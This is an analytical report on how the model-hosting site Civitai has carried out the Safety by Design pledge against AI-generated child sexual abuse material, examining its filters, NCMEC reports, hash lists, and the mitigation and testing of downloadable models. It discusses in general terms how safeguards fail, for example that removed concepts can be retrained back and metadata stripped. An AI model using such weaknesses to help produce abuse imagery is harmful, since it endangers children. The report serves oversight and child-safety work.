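# Civitai and the Safety by Design pledge against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

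## What Civitai signed, and how compliance is checked

Civitai is a website where people share, download and run AI models that generate images. In April 2024 the company signed Safety by Design, principles for keeping generative AI from producing or spreading child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, wrote the principles with several AI companies and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology. Most of the other signatories, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, build AI models. Civitai mostly hosts models made by its users, which is much of the reason its record is hard to judge.

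The principles repeatedly refer to AI-generated CSAM and child sexual exploitation material (CSEM). AI-generated CSAM, which Thorn's reports shorten to AIG-CSAM, is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI. It includes fully synthetic pictures and real ones with generated elements added. CSEM is a wider category that includes grooming, sexual extortion, advertising or soliciting CSAM, and images and text that sexualize children.

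### The company and its models

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai in November 2022 for hobbyists who used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. Stable Diffusion is a base model, a large general model from which users make specialized versions. They often do this with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that teaches the base model a particular person, style or subject. In December 2023 the journalist Sharon Goldman reported in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* that the company had 15 people, 10 million unique visitors a month and $5 million in funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Those figures seem to have come from the company. Wei and Zhu (2024) counted 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images that users had shared on the site by 15 December 2023. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026)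 used a later dataset of over 230,000 models and more than 40 million images.

A user can run one of these models in two ways. In on-site generation, the user types a description, called a prompt, into Civitai's website, and a model running on a server Civitai controls produces the picture. (Thorn calls models that run this way cloud-hosted.) Civitai can screen the prompt before the model runs, change how the model behaves, inspect the picture before the user gets it, and close the account. With a downloadable model, the user copies the file to a private computer and runs it there. Civitai then sees neither the prompts nor the pictures, and it cannot take the file back. A Civitai representative acknowledged this to Goldman in a VentureBeat article, which survives in a repost, AIPressRoom's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. Because Civitai's filters don't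 apply once a user has the file, the decision that matters is whether to offer it.

### Before the pledge

Civitai says it opened its on-site generator to the public in September 2023. It lacked the computing power to run the generator alone, so it sent users' prompts to a supplier, OctoML, which produced the images on Amazon's servers. On 5 December 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked Slack messages and other internal material from OctoML, that people at the supplier thought some of the images they were generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography", and that OctoML had nevertheless decided to keep Civitai as a customer.

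404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* described two safeguards that Civitai added on the day of the report. One blocked prompts that paired certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and the other was an automatic adjustment meant to keep children out of any picture with a mature theme. An archived counter on Civitai's site showed that Civitai had applied the adjustment to over 1.4 million images by that evening. OctoML then put its own filter on all sexually explicit output, and by Saturday 9 December, within the same week, it had ended the relationship. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* also reported the split. Civitai declined to comment to 404 Media. It told users to take complaints about the filter to OctoML, and said it was looking for a supplier "who believes in the open source way".

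404 Media's evidence was the supplier's private judgement of what it was generating, and prompts in which users had plainly tried to make abusive images. That is enough to establish that people were using Civitai's generator for this purpose and that the supplier knew, but how many such images the generator produced is unknown.

Maier responded most fully to 404 Media's months of coverage in the interview with Goldman, which came out on 6 December, before the news of OctoML's withdrawal. Maier said that the stories mischaracterized what most people did on the site, and that bad actors were "such a small portion" of its users. Half of the staff worked on moderation, according to Maier, and the company's rules already banned all sexual depictions of minors and all photorealistic pictures of them. 404 Media had reported that 60% of the site's content was unsuitable for work. Maier objected that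 this figure came from 50,000 images made in June 2023, when the generator was still in internal testing. Civitai said that less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13" or above.

Goldman asked why Maier had not banned sexual content, as some competitors had. Maier, who grew up Mormon and said he did not like pornography, answered with the parable in which servants must let weeds and wheat grow together until the harvest, because pulling up the weeds would uproot the wheat too. His practical argument was that users who trained models for pornography had also made the models better at faces, hands and bodies in general, which benefited everyone on the site.

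The parable is a defence of tolerating adult material. It does not address the question OctoML's staff had raised, since Civitai's rules already called for removing sexual images of children on sight. The 20% figure is not much help either, because it covers only what users posted. Civitai told Goldman that users were generating 3 million images a day, more than the 2.7 million that Wei and Zhu found users had shared on the site in its entire history. Nearly everything the generator produced therefore stayed out of public view, and a percentage of public posts can't show what those unseen images contained.

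### The announcement and its text

Thorn and All Tech Is Human had been convening a working group of AI companies since July 2023, five months before the OctoML story, so the pledge did not begin as a response to that story. Thorn (2024) announced the pledge on 23 April 2024. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic (which makes AI video for film studios), Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn's press release leaves out Amazon, but Civitai's own release lists it, and so does *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, by All Tech Is Human's founder (Polgar, 2024). Invoke, another image-generation company, joined in July 2024. Civitai and Hugging Face, the other large public host of AI models, both helped write the accompanying white paper, but Thorn does not list Hugging Face as a signatory.

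The companies made different commitments. Civitai agreed to publish updates every three months, as Thorn had recommended to all of them. Stability AI agreed to annual updates beginning in 2025, and the other large companies also chose to report once a year. Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate". Civitai's published statement has no such qualifier. The company wrote that it "does not develop models" but was joining the others in committing to all the principles, and that many of the measures were "already in place".

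The principles are divided into three parts, each with three sub-principles. Under *Develop*, a company promises to keep CSAM out of its training data, to stress-test its models during development to see whether they can produce abusive material, and to mark generated images so that others can recognize them as AI-generated. *Deploy* covers safeguards against abusive content and conduct in the company's products, responsible hosting of models, and information for and from developers about child safety. Under *Maintain*, the company promises to stop its services from spreading access to harmful tools, to invest in research, and to fight CSAM on its platforms. Established methods for fighting CSAM include hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images, and reporting what is found to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited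 Children (NCMEC) in the United States.

Two passages matter most for a host of third-party models (models made by someone other than the host). The first is in the sub-principle on hosting. A signatory promises to host such models in a way that "minimizes the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM", and to have "clear rules and policies" prohibiting models that generate this material. The requirements are stricter for a company's own models, which it must assess, for example by red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), "implementing mitigations before hosting". The sentence on third-party models does not require any testing, and it gives no number or deadline for "minimizes". It is also unclear whether models that "generate" abusive material include general models that may do so if a user pushes them, or only models built for the purpose.

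The second passage, on harmful tools, is stricter. In it, Civitai promises to remove from its platform and search results any models built specifically to produce AI-generated CSAM, and any services that "nudify" pictures of children, making a clothed child appear naked. For the larger class of models that could be misused but weren't built for abuse, Civitai promises only its best effort.

Thorn had made that distinction more clearly in an earlier draft. As the white paper neared completion, Thorn and All Tech Is Human gave the US standards agency NIST a summary of its recommendations in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. Hosts were to assess every model before making it available. If a model could produce AI-generated CSAM, either on request or inadvertently, the host should withhold it until it was fixed or restrict it to on-site generation, where filters work. Models optimized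 to produce such material should not be on the platform at all.

It is unclear whether Civitai committed to recommendations of this kind, which Thorn calls mitigations. According to *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), some signatories committed only to the principles, while others also committed to the "more granular recommended mitigations". Civitai's statement suggests the fuller commitment, since it refers readers to the white paper for the "specific mitigations we will take". But the same sentence calls those mitigations recommended, and Thorn's page for the principles describes them as measures that "may be applied" (Thorn, 2024). It is safe to say only that Civitai accepted the principles outright and pointed to the white paper for how it would carry them out. Thorn has held Civitai to the stricter reading. In its first progress report,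 it told the company that meeting the hosting commitment would require systematic assessment of the models on its site.

### Survey, grades and gaps

Thorn checks compliance by surveying each company about the steps it has taken and the figures it can provide, and sometimes follows up with an interview. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) lists, for each sub-principle, what Civitai reported, what it had "not yet implemented", and what figures it supplied. Thorn calls the second item the gap, meaning the difference between what a company promised and what it says it has done. Rebecca Portnoff, who led Thorn's data science, wrote that Thorn had not "independently confirmed, investigated or audited" any of this information.

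Each sub-principle gets one of four grades. "Not applicable" means the company says it has no product of the relevant kind. "Not started" means work has not begun, and "some progress" covers anything from a first step to a nearly finished job. "No current gaps observed" means the company has met the commitment if its own description is accurate, though Thorn adds that a gap may open later as abusers change their methods. Civitai received the following grades in the first report, from July 2024, and the third, which covered November 2024 to January 2025:

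| Sub-principle | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop: training data | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Develop: stress-testing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Develop: marking generated images | Not started | Not started |
| Deploy: safeguards in products | Some progress | No current gaps observed |
| Deploy: responsible hosting | Some progress | Some progress |
| Deploy: developers' responsibility | Not started | Not started |
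| Maintain: harmful tools | Some progress | Some progress |
| Maintain: research | No current gaps observed | No current gaps observed |
| Maintain: fighting CSAM | Some progress | Some progress |

In July 2024, Civitai had one sub-principle without gaps, four with some progress, two not started and two that did not apply. These ratings had not changed by the second *Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), for which Civitai provided new figures but no new measures, explaining that other work had taken priority. In the third report, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), one sub-principle moved from some progress to no gaps after Civitai reported that it now scanned the images its on-site generator produced. The other ratings stayed the same.

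Civitai's one clean grade in July 2024 was for investing in research, and it rested on a description of activities. When Thorn asked how much the company had invested, Civitai answered that the figure would be ready for the next report. A grade of "not applicable" can also make a company look better than it should. Civitai received that grade for cleaning training data because it trains no base models, but the problem this sub-principle addresses is still present on its site. Hadero (2023), for the Associated Press, reported on research that had found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in the data behind popular image generators, and Portnoff noted that Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the base models Civitai hosts, had learned from such data. Thorn's report covers those models under hosting, so the first line of the table doesn't reflect the problem.

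Relying on a company's description can also produce mistakes. Thorn's first report originally credited Civitai with screening the images that users uploaded to its on-site generator. After publication, Civitai pointed out that the generator did not accept images, which an auditor would have seen by opening the website. Thorn corrected the text and added a footnote, but the second report still contains the old description.

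For the annual report of October 2025, Thorn loosened the format so that companies could answer the survey, link to their own transparency documents, or do both. Companies that answered could still decline the analysis of their gaps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied links. In the chapter on training data, Portnoff and Simpson published an assessment of gaps for Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, the three companies that had been reporting quarterly, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or Mistral AI. The public therefore knows more about Civitai's shortcomings than about those of most larger signatories, partly because Civitai let Thorn list them, so the companies can't be ranked fairly by their number of published gaps.

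Thorn does not verify what companies report, so a company that wants a good grade can describe its safeguards generously. Thorn's review of the first year, *Safety by Design* (2025), again discloses that the companies' data was unverified. It also lists "Independent evaluation matters" among its lessons, on the ground that outsiders notice what internal teams miss. Civitai's admissions deserve more trust than its reported successes, because it had little to gain from telling Thorn that it had not started on two commitments, or that it had been busy with other things for three months.

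Thorn (2025) defends this method by describing the progress reports as one of three pillars in a longer plan. The reports are meant to inform the public and apply pressure "where necessary". The other two pillars are work with standards bodies, which could open the way to third-party audits, and advice to legislators on what is technically feasible. The standards work has advanced somewhat. In September 2025, a working group that Thorn led the effort to set up at IEEE, the engineering association, voted to send a draft standard on child safety in AI to ballot. Testing whether a model can produce CSAM also faces a legal obstacle, because the test may produce CSAM, which may be a crime even for the tester. Thorn wants formal partnerships between companies and public bodies so that such testing can be lawful.

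That is a fair explanation of why no audit exists yet. For now, publicity is the only way to put pressure on Civitai under the pledge, and Civitai's business partners have had stronger means. OctoML cut off a whole category of images within days of a news story. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. When Civitai told Thorn that other work had come first, Thorn published that response and repeated its list of gaps.

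The reports have also become less frequent. Civitai promised an update every three months. Three appeared on schedule, followed by an annual report that also served as the fourth update. Thorn has since moved to yearly reports for companies "who choose to participate". In late August 2026, the newest report on Thorn's progress reports page was from October 2025. The first annual report came out six months after the end of the period it covered, so on the same timetable a second one, covering the period to April 2026, would not yet have been due.

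## Images generated and uploaded on Civitai's site

The pledge commits Civitai to combating abusive content in its on-site generator and to detecting and removing it elsewhere on the site, including in images users upload. Nearly everything known about how well this works comes from figures Civitai gave Thorn. Outsiders have measured what users post, but not how much abusive content the filters catch.

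### From prompt to report

Civitai told Thorn that it screens prompts before generating images, using keyword matching and a machine-learning classifier that also considers the user's earlier prompts to judge intent. According to *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a Civitai post about its moderation, the keyword rules covered 18,000 concepts and permutations at the start of 2025, and a moderation service from OpenAI also scanned the prompts. Civitai said this system responded slowly to new kinds of abuse, because each one required a developer to write a patch and get it through review, which took days.

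Civitai immediately warns users whose prompts trigger the filter, and suspends those who try repeatedly. Between joining the pledge and April 2025, it counted 338,292 prompts that violated its rules on CSEM, and 1,691,460 warnings. It attributed the difference to showing warnings early, before it has established what the user intends. But the second number is exactly five times the first, and the same is true of the figures for January 2025 (252,511 prompts and 1,262,555 warnings). Two separate counts are unlikely to produce exactly the same ratio twice, so Civitai probably calculated the warnings from the prompts. In October 2024 it had given the same figure, over 120,000, for both, which is another reason not to rely on the number of warnings.

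In July 2024, Portnoff found that Civitai had no system for filtering and comprehensively reviewing the images its generator produced. Moderators saw an image only if its prompt had raised suspicion or a user had reported it. This was still the case in October. Civitai later began scanning the finished images, which led Portnoff to drop this gap from the third report. The scanning relied on Civitai's own detectors, which Civitai said checked every generated image for signs of minors and for sexually explicit or mature content.

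That report covered November 2024 to January 2025, but *From Regex to Real-Time* dates the scanning of generated images with a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets pictures as well as text) to March 2025. The post mentions no output scanner among the safeguards in place at the start of that year. Civitai may have had simpler detectors first and left them out of the post, or it may have told Thorn about a system that was not yet fully running.

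Civitai says that people review every prompt and picture its automated filters flag. This is plausible for prompts, since the filters flagged 338,292 in a year, or a little over 900 a day. When a reviewer confirms that a generated picture is CSAM, Civitai reports it to NCMEC. It had made 191 such reports by April 2025. Civitai also told Thorn that it had difficulty applying a consistent standard to cartoon and anime-style children and that it sends doubtful cases to senior moderators. The number of confirmed pictures therefore depends partly on those moderators' judgment.

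Civitai reported all of the following figures, which are running totals since April 2024:

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts | over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| AI-generated CSAM confirmed in generator output | over 100 | 178 | 191 |
| CSAM found on the site | 2 | 61 | 91 |
| AI-generated CSAM found on the site | over 100 | 178 | 242 |
| User reports of all violations | over 200,000 | 560,555 | 710,256 |
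| Accounts banned | not given | 17,436 | 21,842 |

The 191 and the 242 overlap and should not be added together, because until January 2025 Civitai gave the same figures for AI-generated CSAM in the generator's output and on the site as a whole. Civitai banned the 21,842 accounts for various kinds of violations, and nobody outside the company knows how many belonged to people who had tried to make or share CSAM.

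Comparing companies by their reports to NCMEC is even harder. Invoke detected 3,302 violating prompts and sent NCMEC the same number of reports. Civitai detected about a hundred times as many prompts but sent only 191 reports about generated pictures, because it waits for a reviewer to confirm an image. A company that sends more reports doesn't necessarily send more useful ones. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* named Invoke among 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to establish where the offence took place. The list covers only companies that made at least 100 reports that year, so Civitai may be absent because its reports were good or because it filed too few.

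NCMEC's reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick it for different reasons. Of the 1.5 million AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon. These concerned suspected CSAM in training data and contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Civitai says its own reports identify the model that generated an image when it knows which one, which would give investigators much more information than the ticked box alone.

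### Why so few confirmed images

In January 2025, Civitai added that its 252,511 violating prompts were 0.027% of all requests. These figures imply about 935 million requests (918 to 953 million, allowing for rounding) in roughly nine months, or 3.3 million a day, which is consistent with the 3 million images a day that Civitai claimed in December 2023. About one request in 3,700 was counted as violating, or about 900 a day. This count includes only the prompts the filter recognized, so any it missed are counted as non-violating.

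The 191 confirmed pictures are a tiny number compared with hundreds of millions of requests. A very good prompt filter could explain this, because a blocked prompt produces no picture for the output scanner to find. Civitai also applies add-ons that suppress certain concepts in the models it runs, which should reduce the number further. But the number would also be small if the scanner missed most abusive pictures.

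Civitai had confirmed more than 100 abusive pictures by October 2024, before it reported any systematic scanning of outputs. Between January and April 2025, with scanning in place, it confirmed only 13 more, although it caught another 85,781 violating prompts. The count should have jumped if many abusive pictures had been getting past the older safeguards and the scanner was good at spotting them. The small increase means that either few were getting past or the scanner wasn't finding them, but the count doesn't show which.

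To measure what the filters miss, trained reviewers would have to look at a random sample of the pictures that no filter flagged. Civitai did not give Thorn results from such a review. No outsider appears to have tested the filters since the pledge. 404 Media looked at them earlier, in December 2023, when Civitai's documentation said that its new automatic adjustment worked only "as much as possible within the current parameters of the technology". The academic studies address a different question. For example, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei et al., 2024) examined only models and images that users had chosen to share.

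### What an accuracy of 75% to 80% means

Civitai told Thorn that its in-house image detectors were right 75% to 80% of the time. It had given the same range in July 2024, when it was using them on uploaded images.

An invented example shows why that is a problem. Suppose that one image in 10,000 violates the rules, and that a detector is right 80% of the time on violating and innocent images alike. Out of 10,000 images, it would have an 80% chance of catching the violating one, but it would also wrongly flag 20% of the other 9,999, or about 2,000 images. At 75% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 2,500.

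Civitai could not run its generator with such a detector. At 3.3 million requests a day and one picture per request, it would flag some 660,000 pictures daily. Reviewing them at one second each would take 23 eight-hour shifts. Civitai says that people check every flagged picture, but the company had 15 employees in December 2023, so it must be flagging far fewer. It may flag a picture only when one detector identifies a minor and another identifies sexual content, or only when a detector's confidence score is very high. Stricter conditions reduce false alarms but let more abusive pictures through.

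A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. In the example above, a detector that labeled every image innocent would be 99.99% accurate and catch nothing. Civitai's 75% to 80% therefore probably comes from a test set with a much larger share of violating images than real traffic contains. It would be more useful to report separately the share of violating images the detectors catch and the share of innocent ones they flag. In the third report, Civitai also promised accuracy figures for a new version of its prompt classifier "in time for the next report". Portnoff and Simpson reprinted that promise in the annual report, which still didn't include the figures.

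Estimating age is probably the hardest part of screening these images. Metaphysic told Thorn that its tools detected sexual content with about 95% accuracy but did worse at estimating age. Wagner and Cetinić found that the share of Civitai's images that were unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. If the output of Civitai's generator is similar, detecting sexual content does little to narrow the search, and screening depends on judging whether the person in the picture looks like a child.

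Thorn's finding of no gap means that Civitai reported having a scanner, and Thorn set no minimum for how well the scanner had to work.

### Hash lists, search warnings and provenance

As of the annual report, three safeguards were still missing or incomplete. The most important is matching uploads against a verified list of known CSAM. Civitai keeps fingerprints of images it has removed, which stops users from posting them again. This check doesn't catch images that are new to Civitai, even if police already know about them. NCMEC maintains a verified list that would. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint, and by the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. Known images do recirculate; fewer than half of the 29.4 million images companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

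Civitai told Thorn in July 2024 that it was seeking a licence for Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a matching system that would let it use NCMEC's list, and it was still seeking one at the time of the annual report. The delay may not have been entirely Civitai's fault, because Microsoft had to grant the licence. But PhotoDNA was not the only option, since OpenAI and, at one time, Mistral AI reported using Thorn's own matching service. Hash matching would help catch photographs of real abuse that users upload, but it would do little against newly generated images, which are not on any list.

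Civitai's site also lacked a simpler safeguard, a warning when someone searched for abusive models. Thorn noted this in all four reports. Civitai said it still had to decide which searches should trigger a warning, find wording that didn't accuse people, and do the technical work. These are real tasks, but Civitai had already dealt with similar ones for its generator, which had warnings by July 2024.

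The third concerns provenance, meaning information that shows where a picture came from. Investigators need to know quickly whether an image shows a real child who may be in danger, and realistic synthetic pictures can delay them. Civitai made some progress in its first year. It said in the annual report that every picture and video from its generator carried metadata (information stored in the file alongside the image) with a job number that can be traced to the person who made it. Portnoff and Simpson objected that metadata can be removed, and that Civitai had not yet assessed and improved its method with deliberate misuse in mind. A watermark in the picture itself is harder to remove, and Google and Meta reported using invisible ones. The pledge only requires a company to consider watermarks "as technically feasible", and Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI had the same gap as Civitai.

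### The training data Civitai says it doesn't have

Thorn's "not applicable" grade for training data is based on Civitai's statement that it develops no models. But Civitai runs a service that trains LoRAs on pictures users upload.

Portnoff and Simpson described the safeguards on this trainer in the annual report. Civitai said it checked all uploaded datasets, using metadata, detection tools from the company Hive and human reviewers. If a dataset contained any pictures of minors, reviewers also looked for adult sexual content in it, because a model trained on both may be able to combine them. Civitai found 74 items of CSAM in these datasets and reported them all to NCMEC. It classified none of them as AI-generated, so at least some users had uploaded what appear to be images of real abuse.

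Thorn put this information under the promise to fight CSAM on the platform. The annual report's section on training data, nearly forty pages earlier, repeats that Civitai has no datasets, and it identifies no gap. The pledge's wording partly supports Thorn, since it refers to "our training datasets" and these datasets belong to users. Thorn was also consistent, because it treated the datasets that Invoke's customers upload the same way.

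Still, the placement is misleading. The promise exists because a model trained on abusive images can learn to produce more of them, and that risk is the same whoever owns the images. Civitai's service does the training, and Civitai can refuse the job. Its checks are much like those expected of a developer under the pledge, so a grade for them might have been fairly good, but it would also have drawn attention to two weaknesses. Civitai was checking these uploads without a verified hash list, the best tool for finding known CSAM, and it did not say whether the checks always finished before training began.

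### Changes since April 2025

The newest information comes from a November 2025 post by Civitai, which partly advertises its moderation and gives no new figures for CSAM. Civitai now uses a tool from the company Moonbounce that lets its policy staff rewrite a rule and test it on hundreds of images before it takes effect. Civitai says the tool cut weeks of work to hours when payment processors wanted new categories of content controlled in April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported the resulting bans. In May, Civitai introduced a game in which users rate images, and it says they now submit millions of ratings a month. It has also turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of its site, into a separate service for safe-for-work material.

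Civitai concluded from the year that "speed of iteration matters more than initial accuracy". That is reasonable for deciding whether a picture is too explicit for a general audience, because Civitai can correct a wrong rating the next day. It is a poor rule for CSAM, because improving the filter can't retrieve an abusive picture that the generator has already delivered to a user.

The change most relevant to the pledge is a partnership with Thorn to detect CSAM in both generated and uploaded content. The partnership may close the gap on hash lists, but Civitai did not say whether it includes hash matching or only a classifier, and Thorn offers both. It also means Thorn will report on a safeguard it helps provide.

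## Models offered for download

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so the filters on Civitai's servers can't check what it produces. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, calls content moderation "not feasible" for openly distributed models. Civitai has to act before offering a model, by examining it, altering it so that it can't produce abusive pictures, or declining to host it.

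Thorn holds that the promise to host third-party models responsibly requires this. In the annual report of October 2025, Portnoff and Simpson listed three gaps:

- Civitai did not assess new models for their ability to produce CSAM or CSEM before hosting them.
- It had no process for assessing the models it already hosted.
- It had not added mitigations to the hosted models that were known to have this ability, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives.

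Portnoff had described the same three problems in July 2024.

### What Civitai checks and removes

Civitai told Thorn that it uses its own tools and those of the company Hive to check a model's metadata, tags, filenames and sample images for signs of minors. These checks may catch an uploader who advertises a model's abusive purpose, but could miss an abusive model with an innocent-looking page.

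Otherwise, Civitai relies largely on its users to report abusive models. By its own count, they had filed 13,156 reports of models violating its child safety rules by April 2025. A user who reports a model must show that the model itself produced the offending content. This requirement protects uploaders from false accusations, but a user who generates such an image as proof could be committing a crime. Civitai acknowledged that, without formal stress testing, it may be slow to find abusive models.

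Once Civitai confirms that a model is abusive, it removes the file and adds its fingerprint to an internal list, which blocks anyone from uploading the same file again. In July 2024 it did not search its existing collection for other copies. Portnoff noted that by the third report it was doing so every day. This is the clearest improvement in how Civitai handles downloadable models.

Civitai reported these running totals, counted from April 2024:

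| | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models removed because they could produce AI-generated CSAM or CSEM | 198 | 282 |
| Of these, models restored after mitigation | 15 | 15 |
| Models removed because someone had built them to produce AI-generated CSAM | 183 | 258 |
| Blocked attempts to upload such purpose-built models | not given | 380 |

It is unclear from Thorn's reports whether the 282 and the 258 models overlap. The January figures suggest they do, because 198 models minus the 15 restored equals the other count, 183. By April the same subtraction gives 267, nine more than the 258 purpose-built models Civitai reported. Adding the two counts would therefore probably count most of the models twice.

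The reported totals for blocked uploads conflict. Thorn put the running total at over 400 in October 2024, but Civitai reported 380 six months later, and a running total can't fall. Civitai said in January that it was changing how it tracked these attempts, so the later figure may be a recount or may cover a shorter period.

The 282 removals are equivalent to about one in 800 of the 230,000 models in Wagner and Cetinić's dataset. This ratio doesn't show how common such models are, because Civitai mostly finds the ones that somebody reports, and the total depends on how thoroughly it searches. In October 2024 Civitai said it was removing 5 to 10 problematic models a month, or 30 to 60 in half a year, but by January it had removed 183 purpose-built ones. The daily search for copies may explain part of the increase.

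Civitai could also draw on Thorn's list of fingerprints of models that Thorn has verified were built to produce AI-generated CSAM. Invoke told Thorn that it blocks every model on that list. Portnoff and Simpson mention only the internal list for Civitai. If Civitai doesn't also use Thorn's list, it has to find models on its own that Thorn has already identified.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the membranes

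Thorn's main example of a model that needs mitigation is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose model that nobody built for abuse. In 2023, David Thiel at Stanford found CSAM in its training data. In a second paper that year, Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Portnoff reported that the model could produce CSAM. Thorn later found that, as of November 2024, it was the most popular base model among offenders on dark web forums devoted to child sexual abuse. Portnoff and Thorn are therefore judging Civitai partly on their own research. Models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 start from its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they can inherit its ability to produce CSAM.

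Cleaning the training data would not be enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless substitute. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could still generate the combination. They also cite a study in which models could generate images of children wearing glasses, a stand-in for nudity, even after researchers removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data.

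Thorn treats Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a gap, and so applies the hosting promise to general models as well as purpose-built ones. To keep the promise on that reading, Civitai would have to alter or withdraw much of what its site offers. Civitai has not disputed the reading in its answers to Thorn, and says it is working on mitigations for the whole Stable Diffusion 1.5 family.

Civitai chose a mitigation called a semi-permeable membrane, which Mengyao Lyu and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. The membrane is a very small add-on that attaches to the layers of an image model. In training, it learns to steer the model away from one concept while affecting the model's other abilities as little as possible, and the name refers to this selective blocking. Civitai told Thorn that it trains several membranes on different concepts and merges them into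 one.

In on-site generation, Civitai can attach the membrane every time the model runs, and the user cannot detach it. A user who downloads a model controls all of its parts and can leave out the membrane if it is a separate file. Civitai could instead build the change into the model's weights, which would be harder to undo, but Kale and colleagues warn that further training easily reverses such changes. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, also cites several studies that found weaknesses in removing concepts from openly distributed models.

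Putting the same mitigations into Civitai's downloadable models, as Thorn demands, would therefore make abuse less convenient, but it wouldn't stop a determined and skilled offender. Restricting a model to on-site generation is a stronger safeguard. Civitai says it already does this with certain models, though it hasn't told Thorn how many.

Progress on the downloadable models has been slow. In July 2024, Civitai used membranes only in on-site generation. By January 2025, it had applied its approach to "a single series of models" and was testing whether to extend it to all models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Portnoff and Simpson repeated that description in the annual report.

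Portnoff had also given Civitai the option, in July 2024, of removing access to the models. The third report and the annual report discuss only mitigation. Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not delete existing copies or stop other sites from offering it, but Civitai could have done it at once without new technology. In its answers to Thorn, Civitai gave no reason for keeping unmodified versions available while it worked on the membranes.

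Civitai is hard to compare with other companies. Kale and colleagues write that platforms like Hugging Face generally prohibit third-party models that can produce AI-generated CSAM, but that enforcement varies. Hugging Face has not signed the pledge, so Thorn doesn't publish a list of its gaps. Invoke told Thorn that it had policies and enforcement covering Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives, and Portnoff and Simpson saw no gap there. But Invoke lets customers load models they already have and doesn't distribute models to the public, so its task is easier than Civitai's.

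### A test expected "later this year"

Civitai planned to assess each new model by running a fixed set of prompts through it on an isolated group of processors and having automated detectors examine the resulting pictures. In the July 2024 report, Civitai hoped to have a trial version "later this year". It repeated "later this year" in its third report, which ran to January 2025, and in its annual report in October 2025.

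Civitai attributed the delay to the number and variety of uploads, a shortage of hardware, and the lack of any automated method for assessing models. The hardware explanation is not fully convincing. Based on the model counts of Wei and Zhu and of Wagner and Cetinić, users appear to have added roughly 400 models a day in 2024. Testing each with 100 pictures would mean generating 40,000 pictures a day, a little over 1% of the requests that Civitai's generator appears to handle. Loading hundreds of different models would require more computing, and the number of uploads may have grown. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a case study in which Civitai reported hundreds of thousands of LoRAs trained in one month, although users need not publish everything they train. Even so, Civitai seems to have had enough computing power to test at least some models, such as the most downloaded.

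The law is a more serious obstacle. In a September 2025 talk, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025), Portnoff said it was legally ambiguous whether image and video models could be tested by trying to generate CSAM. In July 2026, Kale, Portnoff and their colleagues wrote more firmly that intentionally generating CSAM, even as a test, is illegal in the United States for AI companies and for reporting hotlines such as NCMEC. Only law enforcement may do so, they wrote, and police may lack the money or expertise to test models. They asked policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to do this work. Civitai's plan would therefore be lawful only if its prompts did not seek abusive pictures. Neither Civitai nor Portnoff raised this difficulty when describing the plan in the progress reports.

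Companies get around this by testing proxies, which are lawful concepts that stand in for the illegal one. Civitai could check separately whether a model draws realistic children and whether it draws adult sexual content, and treat a model that does both as dangerous. This would probably flag many general models, and it also carries some legal risk. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research showing that even unmodified base models have some potential to produce CSAM unintentionally.

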